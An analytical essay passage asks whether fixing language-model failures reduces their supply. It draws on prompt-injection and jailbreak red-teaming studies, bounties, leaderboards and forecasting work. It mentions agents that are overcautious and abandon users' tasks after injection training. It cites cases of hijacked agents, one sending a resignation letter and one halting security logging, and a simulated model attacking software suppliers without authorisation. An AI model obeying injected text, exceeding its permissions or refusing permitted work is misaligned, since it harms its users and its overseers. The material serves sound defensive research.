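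An experiment on prompt injection shows how much such counts can vary. Prompt injection is an attack on AI agents, which are models that can act for a user, for instance by reading and sending email. The attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes how researchers at three universities ran two automated attack tools against a small model in 560 practice tasks. One tool, PISmith, found 7,132 working attacks, and the other, RL-Hammer, found 4,282. PISmith's attacks succeeded in 385 of the tasks, but the researchers think many of the attacks were rewordings of a few tricks, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished. The number of failures PISmith found therefore depends on whether we count attacks,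 tasks or tricks.

Training on the larger collection also produced the weaker defence. The researchers retrained the model on each tool's attacks, then tested it against three attacks not included in its training. The most successful one worked in 19 of 40 tasks after training on PISmith's collection and in 11 after training on RL-Hammer's. The gap of eight tasks could partly be chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups.

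Software has a milder version of the counting problem. For example, one CVE entry for Firefox covered 154 bugs, but Mozilla could still list them separately because each needed its own code change. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that there is no agreed standard for what counts as a new attack on a language model. Someone can make a model produce harmful text just by asking it to repeat that text, which reveals no meaningful weakness.

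Without an agreed rule for when two failures count as the same, the overlap between two searches is a poor guide to how many failures remain. Suppose two testers each find 50 jailbreaks. If a judge decides that 25 of the first tester's jailbreaks match the second's, the capture-recapture formula gives an estimated total of 100. A stricter judge who accepts only five matches would get 500.

### Fixes that change probabilities

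After the bounds check, an overlong name fails every time. Training usually just makes the harmful answer rarer. Suppose one jailbreak attempt in 20 worked before the training and one in 200 works afterwards. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds grows with their number, just as a fuzzer's chance of triggering a flaw does:

| Attempts | Chance of success before training | Chance of success after training |
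|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 39% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 99% |

The training makes an attacker's average search ten times as long. This stops most people who give up after ten tries, but hardly anyone who can automate a thousand of them. The training can therefore help a developer keep many attackers from finding failures, even if it never removes them.

Real attempts are not independent, because some targets are much harder to attack than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates of strong attacks against one Anthropic model as 4.7 per cent for one attempt, 33.6 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates for ten and a hundred would have been 38 and 99 per cent.

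The size of an improvement also depends on whether we count attempts or targets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports a test in which an attack tool from the security company Gray Swan made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The tool succeeded in 7.03 per cent of its attempts against the previous model, Opus 4.8, and at least once in 23 scenarios. It succeeded in 0.56 per cent of its attempts against Opus 5, and at least once in 13 scenarios. Successful attempts fell by 92 per cent, from about 560 to 45, but the number of scenarios with at least one success fell by only 43 per cent. Gray Swan had trained the tool on earlier models, so a tool trained on Opus 5 itself would probably do better.

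A trained fix is also less likely to last. A bounds check stays in place until somebody changes the code, but any further training of a model changes the same weights that the fix changed. Anyone with a copy of the weights can also train the model to stop refusing. Developers sometimes try to remove the dangerous knowledge itself (called unlearning), but Rando and colleagues cite studies in which models could no longer produce certain information but may still have contained it.

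### Effects on other behaviour

The bounds check affects only names over 64 bytes, which a developer can confirm by comparing the old and new code. In a model, the same weights contribute to many behaviours, so training the chatbot to refuse the novelist's request might also make it refuse a toxicologist's legitimate question. Rando and colleagues describe the same conflict in unlearning, where a developer may want to remove a model's knowledge of biological weapons but keep its expertise in virology.

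Standard training against prompt injection can also make agents too cautious. Help Net Security reports that they can learn to stop work whenever data look suspicious, which blocks the attack but abandons the user's task. The university researchers avoided this with PIPETTE, which trains an agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Their model completed 64.95 per cent of ordinary tasks after training, up from 61.86 per cent. Training can therefore avoid side effects in at least some cases, though a test of ordinary tasks can't cover everything a general-purpose model does.

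Developers have to measure both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it fails to complete permitted ones. In Anthropic's tests of coding agents, Opus 5 refused 89.00 per cent of malicious requests, while Sonnet 5, an earlier model, refused 92.37 per cent. Opus 5 completed 99.82 per cent of permitted requests, compared with 91.55 per cent for Sonnet 5. A count of harmful answers alone would not show this second, larger difference. The models differ in many ways, so we can't attribute these results to stricter training.

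### When a new model replaces the old one

A new version of Firefox inherits most of its predecessor's code, including its flaws and fixes. A new AI model trained from scratch inherits none of its predecessor's fixes directly, but developers can reuse the examples that produced them. Anthropic reports in *Claude in Chrome is generally available* that it keeps a growing library of successful prompt injections and uses it to train later models. Software makers similarly keep tests for old bugs and run them on each new version.

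A new model can improve in some respects and get worse in others. Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 in most of Anthropic's safety tests and was more accurate overall, but it invented facts slightly more often. Improvement also varies between developers' models. In a Gray Swan test of prompt injection, attackers' chance of success within 15 attempts was 5.5 per cent against Opus 4.8 and 2.0 per cent against Opus 5. It hardly changed between OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (20.8 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol (20.0 per cent). Anthropic published these comparisons and helped build the test, but the small change between the OpenAI models does not depend on how they compare with Anthropic's.

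Geer considered replacing software so fast that attackers would face a moving target. Replacing models may not have this effect, because an attack on one model often works on others. Gray Swan's test used 1,130 attacks chosen because they work on more than one model.

Old tests can also make a new model look safer than it is. No attack in Anthropic's original browser test succeeded against its three newest models, so Anthropic retired the test. It then used stronger attacks from professional testers, and 3.8 per cent of those that reached Opus 5 succeeded. Similarly, a fuzzer can stop finding flaws in a program that still has many.

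### The lack of a full specification

Everyone agrees that a program should not write a user's name into neighbouring memory. The rules for software are sometimes unwritten, as in Spring's example of the name server, but an organisation can usually settle them once somebody asks. For a model, "do not give harmful answers" is much harder to turn into a rule. Rando and colleagues note that, unless they are experts, even people have trouble judging whether a model's bomb-making instructions would work.

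Researchers therefore often use another language model as a judge. Many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. A defence that filters outputs with a similar model can score almost perfectly because it makes the same mistakes as the judge. Anthropic's new grading method for prompt injection tests produced fewer false alarms than its old one, so the measured failure rate depended partly on the grader.

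Rando and colleagues also report the opposite view, that jailbreaks are in one respect a simpler problem because a model should never explain how to make explosives, whatever the context. They reply that an attacker can get the same knowledge by asking a series of harmless questions, without any single answer breaking the rule.

Many prompt injections break an agreed rule more clearly than most jailbreaks do. If a user asks for a summary of an email and the agent sends money to a stranger, a test can detect the payment without a judge.

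### What happened with image classifiers

Clear rules have not been enough in the past. From about 2013, researchers studied adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a model err. In a typical test, the attacker may change each colour value in a picture by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and succeeds if the model mistakes a cat for something else. Researchers agreed on what counted as a failure and could search for failures automatically.

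Researchers used adversarial training as a way to fix the failures they found. They generated altered pictures that fooled the model, trained it on those pictures with the correct labels and repeated the process. For some classifiers, they could prove that no change smaller than a certain size would alter the classifier's answer.

Rando and colleagues still consider this "toy" problem largely unsolved after a decade of such work. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes how attackers could often lower the accuracy of a model that outperformed people to the level of random guessing.

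One reason the failures did not run out may be the number of possible inputs. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, and each can be set to up to 17 levels within the limit, so one picture has up to about 10^185,000 permitted variants. A large number of inputs doesn't by itself make failures hard to fix, since a single bounds check in code also handles an enormous number. But developers of image classifiers never found an equivalent of the bounds check, and researchers still don't fully understand why the failures exist.

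### Where attackers and defenders search

In software, attackers and defenders search the same code for flaws, though they may look in different places, as OpenAI's and Mozilla's searches of Firefox suggest. With a language model, an attacker can try any text, including long conversations and documents in any format.

The same model can also behave differently in different products. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent. A developer that tested only the coding environment would have missed this weakness.

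Developers have some advantages in this search. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacking model can try an injection in a simulator, then revise it after reading the agent's reasoning, which outsiders cannot see. In one case it planted an email with hidden instructions in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead.

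The attacking model also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's tests with people or in outside reports, so OpenAI could fix failures that attackers might have found later. But the small overlap between the model's findings and those from other sources suggests that outsiders could find attacks that the model misses. In November 2025, Anthropic wrote that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks.

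### Prompt injection and SQL injection

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, a flaw in websites that use databases. Suppose a website builds a database command by inserting the name a user types. If the user types part of a command instead of a name, the database may run it and reveal every customer's records. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the typed text separately, so the database treats the text only as data.

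David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous. The Centre published the article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in December 2025. Current language models do not separate instructions from data, because both reach the model as tokens in the same prompt. If a job applicant hides "approve this CV" in a CV, nothing inside the model reliably marks those words as data. Developers can train a model to give such text less weight, but David C thinks they may never be able to eliminate the problem the way parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection. Blocking known phrases doesn't help much, because attackers can reword them endlessly.

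SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare in websites, which David C's history of them attributes to better defaults and methods after a decade of break-ins. Developers therefore reduced the flaw mainly by no longer creating it, much as Android's developers did with memory errors. AI developers have no equivalent of parameterised queries, and this may be a greater obstacle than the difficulty of fixing failures one at a time.

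Other specialists see more similarity between software bugs and model failures. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) argues that systems security already deals with bugs that appear only in some runs and with large programs that are hard to understand, so its methods should help with machine learning too. This is a good reason to borrow methods such as layered defences. It is a weaker reason to expect AI failures to run out as they are fixed, because even an intermittent software bug has a cause in the code that a developer can remove.

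Gilles Walbrou of the security company DataDome also compares prompt injection with SQL injection in Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, but adds that agents are "less static" targets. In the same article, Adrien Merveille of Check Point describes an attack on a company whose agents checked its security logs. As in SQL injection, the attackers put a command in a field meant for data, in this case a free-text field of their web requests. The command was to stop logging their address for ten minutes, and the agent followed it.

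Developers' statements about prompt injection became more optimistic between late 2025 and autumn 2026, but none claimed to have eliminated it. In November 2025, Anthropic called it "far from a solved problem" and said that an attack success rate of 1 per cent was still a meaningful risk. A month later, OpenAI wrote that it was unlikely ever to be fully solved, but defended finding and fixing attacks as a familiar lesson from security. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of the software security foundation OWASP still called it an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

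In July, Anthropic's Boris Cherny called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. That result required two separate layers of protection, without which the attack success rate was 3.7 per cent. Even if the scenarios were a fair sample of real use, no successes in 129 would be compatible with a true rate of about 2 per cent.

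Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, concludes that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. A reader replied that the paper he linked to is about jailbreaks and does not prove that prevention is impossible, and that models with a different architecture might separate instructions from data. David C's argument covers only current models, so it does not rule out such an architecture.

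### Advantages of AI developers

AI developers have three advantages that makers of ordinary software often lack, although none of them guarantees depletion.

One round of training can prevent many failures at once, including some that nobody has found. PIPETTE rewards its attack tool for finding new techniques instead of new wordings. Ordinary injection attacks on the agents PIPETTE trained succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time on average. The agents learned a general check, which is closer to adopting a memory-safe language than to fixing one buffer overflow. However, attackers who could revise their injections about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10 per cent of the 40 hardest tasks.

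A company that hosts its own model can also update it for everyone at the same time. OpenAI sent its retrained agent to all Atlas users, whereas many people take months to install a software patch. This weakens Rescorla's argument against disclosure, which depends on the harm to people who have not yet installed the patch. If everyone gets the fix before attackers learn of the flaw, that harm is close to zero and reporting is worthwhile even if rediscovery is unlikely. The same is true of ordinary websites, but not of models that people download and run themselves. Even after a hosted model is fixed, publishing the attack may endanger other companies' models. Unannounced updates also make it harder for outside researchers to tell whether a defence has improved, as Rando and colleagues complain.

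Finally, a separate system can check what a model reads and does. In Anthropic's browser product, one system scans web pages for hidden instructions and another compares each proposed action with the user's request. With both on, none of the stronger attacks succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3 per cent succeeded against another model, Fable 5. Because no detector catches every injection, fixed rules outside the model can also limit which web addresses an agent can open, as Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* describes.

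Adding a second system to check the model helps less when the same attacks fool both. If 4 per cent of attacks fool the model, 10 per cent fool the checker, and the two fail independently, 0.4 per cent of attacks succeed. If every attack that fools the model also fools the checker, the rate stays at 4 per cent. A checker can also block content the agent needs. In one test, a detector called PromptGuard stopped slightly more attacks than PIPETTE, but the agent finished only 16.19 per cent of its users' tasks because the detector discarded whole emails and documents.

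Fixed limits on what an agent may do avoid part of this problem. David C recommends that a model reading a stranger's text keep only the privileges the stranger would have. An agent that cannot send email while it reads a stranger's message cannot forward the user's tax documents, whatever the injected text says. The limit is ordinary code, so developers can fix flaws in it as they would fix a missing bounds check. But it also reduces what the agent can do for its user.

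## What is known about the supply of failures in trained models

Nobody can count all the failures in a trained model, but several groups have measured how long it takes to find one, how many a given effort finds, and how often an attack on one model works on another. These figures resemble the discovery rates, overlaps and prices that researchers use for software vulnerabilities, and share many of their weaknesses.

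### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI companies' misuse safeguards by trying to get past them. It looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of malicious requests.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed ten minutes to get the first to answer requests about biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long. If both systems took the same time to break on average, and a search was equally likely to succeed at any moment, the newer system would take at least 40 times as long to break in about one comparison in 40.

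This measure is closest to the price of an exploit, and it has the same weakness as evidence of depletion. It took ten minutes to find and apply a jailbreak that was already public, and seven hours to develop a new one. Suppose a system has 1,000 jailbreaks, of which one is public and each of the others takes an average of seven hours to find. Blocking the public one would raise an attacker's time from ten minutes to seven hours but leave the other 999 in place. The companies had also added layers of monitoring, which can make an attack harder, as extra barriers do on a phone, without changing how the model itself behaves.

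The increase also applies to only one kind of failure. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the Institute's testing team, gave times of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. A developer that concentrates on biological misuse can make those failures much harder to find while the total number of failures stays the same or grows.

According to The Decoder, the Institute needed six hours in 2026 to develop a universal jailbreak that got OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to answer cyberattack requests. We can't compare this with the seven hours for biological misuse to tell whether safeguards improved or worsened. OpenAI then updated the safeguards. Testing the final version could have given a rare measurement before and after a fix, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from doing so.

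For the next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how staff reproduce each reported jailbreak, fix it and test again. The security company Penligent's blog post *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* reports that the Institute still found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. If that is right, fixing the reported jailbreaks did not exhaust the supply, though it may have made new ones slower to find.

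### A bounty that recorded hours

Studies of bug bounties lacked data on how long hunters worked. Anthropic collected such data when it ran a bounty on HackerOne for a monitoring system designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and about 183 took part. Participants had to find a single approach that would get detailed answers to ten test questions.

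Anthropic estimated from a survey that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, or about 26 hours each, though the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 3,242 to 7,417 hours. It paid $50 per survey response and almost $3,000 in all, which implies just under 60 responses.

*Constitutional Classifiers* concludes that its system defended the model against universal jailbreaks. But even if nobody had found one in 4,720 hours of testing, we could be 95 per cent confident only that similar testers would need more than about 1,570 hours on average to find one. Specialists may be much faster. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, in The Indian Express, reports that the UK institute found major gaps in every leading model it tested, including Anthropic's Claude.

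Anthropic later tested newer versions of the system in much the same way, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes eight test questions instead of ten. Its query total also excludes participants whom the system rarely refused, since they may have been using their access for other purposes. Because the system and the questions both changed, a difference between the two programmes in hours spent per failure found would not show that earlier fixes had used up the failures.

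### Equal effort on four models

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, ran the same search on four models in 2026. It combined publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 that experts had helped to design, and counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biology. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives these results:

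| Model | Found by random search | Found by expert-guided search | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The search method greatly affected how many jailbreaks were found, as it does with software vulnerabilities. The expert-guided search used half as many attacks but found six times as many jailbreaks in Grok and 13 times as many in Gemini.

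The dollar figures are search costs, which makes them better evidence about difficulty than brokers' advertised prices. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) stresses that they are not market prices and that a skilled attacker could probably find many more jailbreaks. The technical paper, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also warns that the average cost per find does not distinguish separate jailbreaks from minor variants of one. If most of the 448 jailbreaks found in Grok were variants, a few fixes might stop nearly all of them. The counts also depend on the automatic grader, which missed 21 of the 85 Gemini answers that people had judged harmful in one check.

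The two zeros show that developers can make failures hard to find with this set of techniques, but not that no failures remain. If Penligent's account is right, the UK institute's experts had found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 shortly before its launch, although OpenAI had since worked on those it knew about. FAR.AI compared different models at a single point in time, so its results can't show whether the supply of failures in any of them was shrinking.

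### The 2025 competition

The largest published count comes from a public competition that Gray Swan and the UK institute held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make AI agents break their rules, for instance by revealing private data or making forbidden payments. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that more than 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded, across 22 models and 44 scenarios.

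That is one success in about 29 attempts, and less than $3 in prize money per success. Google's early Chrome bounties, by comparison, averaged roughly $1,160. But some of the prizes rewarded the number of successes, which gave participants a reason to submit variants of an attack that already worked. The prize money per distinct failure must therefore have been higher.

Participants did not come close to running out of attacks. The organisers later applied a stricter grader and kept up to five good attacks for each of the 968 combinations of model and scenario. They kept 4,700 out of a maximum of 4,840, so nearly every combination must have had several attacks that passed.

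Many attacks that succeeded on one model also worked on others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models usually worked on weaker ones, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. The organisers tried the selected attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. A single attempt produced a violation in 20 to 60 per cent of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attempts, most models failed in nearly all the scenarios.

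This overlap means the models share a weakness, much as most of the flaws found in PHP 7 were also in PHP 5. It suggests that a new model may begin with many of its predecessors' failures, even if its developer trained it from scratch. Because one person's attack is enough to produce the overlap, it doesn't count as rediscovery and can't help estimate how many failures a model has.

The competition's discovery rate can't show that failures were running out either, because the organisers added new scenarios each week and weekly totals would mix new targets with old ones. To test whether fixes reduce the supply of failures, the organisers would have had to fix the failures found and search again.

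### The same tests on successive models

OpenAI tests each new model on a fixed set of conversations, which it chose because its existing models were handling them badly. It runs the test without the separate safeguards that protect the finished product. The table shows OpenAI's scores converted into the percentage of unsafe answers. The last row is the average of all eight categories in the test, including four not shown.

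| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and harassment | 19.2 | 7.3 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Extremism | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| Gore | 20.0 | 12.3 | 16.9 | 20.0 | 29.2 |
| Average of eight | 8.4 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

The average failure rate fell by nearly half and then rose most of the way back, although the results for hate and harassment alone would suggest that OpenAI had almost solved the problem. Some of these changes may be noise, and OpenAI considers GPT-5.6 similar to its earlier models except on gore. Still, the results show no sign of a steady decline, even for kinds of failure that OpenAI already knew about and tested for.

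A new model can also fail more often in a way that older tests barely covered, which is like the inflow of new vulnerabilities in software. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### Forecasting rare failures

A developer may test a model on a few thousand requests and then release it to users who send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to use a small test to predict how bad the worst case would be in a much larger test.

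Because a model's answers vary, each request has some probability p of producing the unwanted behaviour, even if it looks safe in a single test. Jones and colleagues estimate p for every request in the test and convert it into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises as p rises. Let ψ(n) be the score that only one request in n reaches. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, for the highest scores, the logarithm of this share often falls along a straight line:

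ln(1/n) = aψ(n) + b

Jones and colleagues find a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. Rearranging gives the score to expect for a larger n:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

Because a is negative, the score rises with n. If Q(n) is the probability that corresponds to this score, the result can also be written as

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where k = −1/a and C = e^(b/a). Each tenfold increase in the number of requests therefore multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same fraction.

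Suppose the worst request in 100 has a 0.1 per cent chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 per cent chance. The fraction is then two thirds, and the formula gives these forecasts:

| Number of requests | Forecast for the worst request |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 26% |

In one experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous substances and forecast how likely the worst request was to produce a particular harmful answer. When they used 900 requests to predict the result for 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72 per cent were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed badly, although the probabilities involved were mostly very small.

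The method forecasts a discovery rate, which is what a longer search of the same kind would find in the same model. It works from chances of success, much as Böhme and Falk's analysis of fuzzing does, and has a similar limit. Jones and colleagues assume that later requests resemble those in the test, but a real attacker learns from each refusal and changes approach. They checked their forecasts only for searches up to about 1,000 times the size of the test.

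A forecast for one model can't show that failures are running out, but a developer could compare forecasts made before and after a fix, using the same requests. If the forecast fell at every scale, failures of that kind would have become rarer, not just harder to see in a small test.

OpenAI forecasts failures in ordinary use differently. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model write the last reply and graded the results automatically. It predicted about 8.6 violations of its harassment policy per 100,000 replies. It expected roughly as many violations overall as with GPT-5.5, with more unsafe sexual content (0.07 per cent of replies instead of 0.05) and fewer bad responses about mental health (0.02 per cent instead of 0.03). When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations, the estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2. These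 rates of failure per reply reflect users' risk more directly than a count of jailbreaks does, but few of the conversations would come from determined attackers.

### Ten failures and an automated repair team

The studies so far measure how easily people find failures. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) measured how well AI agents can fix them. It covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, jailbreaks, prompt injection and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). For each kind, five agents running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model and built on whatever raised its scores. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor.

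The agents worked towards three to five public tests per failure. Chen and colleagues measured progress as the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that rose from 60 to 80 per cent on a test closed half the gap to 100 per cent. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each test. This mean is zero if any test shows no improvement. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly harmed mathematics, general knowledge or the ability to follow instructions.

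For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the score on a test that the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held up when another AI model tried to provoke the failure over several turns of conversation. But when the agents worked towards only one test, the improvement did not carry over, which suggests that a narrow set of examples can produce a fix that does not generalize.

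The agents also did better than 28 experienced researchers, but the comparison was uneven. Each researcher had up to eight hours to propose an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' best method was selected from roughly 150 attempts.

In another experiment, an agent prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 and worked on all ten failures together. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65 per cent in simulated conversations, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The agent had used the same kind of conversations to choose its data, so this test was less independent than the unseen tests in the main study.

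Chen and colleagues reduced all ten failures but eliminated none, and they did not measure any other kinds of failure. In the experiments on larger models, they did check whether the fixes made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests or to notice that it was in a test. They acknowledge that fixing one failure can worsen another, so they treated all ten together in the later experiment. They did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

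The closest software measure is μ in Faghani's model, the number of flaws a maker can fix in a year. Chen and colleagues put the agents' running cost at about $4 an hour, so AI developers may soon be able to fix known failures much faster. That would reduce the backlog, but it can't show that the total number of failures is falling, because the agents need a test to work towards and nobody has written tests for unnoticed failures.

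### The experiment nobody has published

None of these studies repeats the same search, with recorded effort, on one model before and after its failures are fixed. Developers and the UK institute come close when they alternate between attacks and repairs, but they have not published how many hours each failure took to find.

A developer could run this experiment with two copies of one model. A team would search both for a fixed number of hours, and the developer would then train one copy to correct the failures found and leave the other unchanged. Comparable teams would then search both copies again. The unchanged copy is needed for comparison because searchers get faster as they become familiar with a system, which could hide the effect of the fixes. The teams would need to agree beforehand on when two failures count as the same. They would also need to look for kinds of failure that the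 developer had not tried to fix, since the training might have made those more common.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. If each find takes seven hours, a 70-hour search yields about ten. A drop from ten to five after the fixes could easily be chance, while a drop from 40 to 20 probably would not be. Finding 40 would take about 280 hours, so searching both copies twice would take about 1,120 hours. Participants in Anthropic's first bounty together worked about four times that long.
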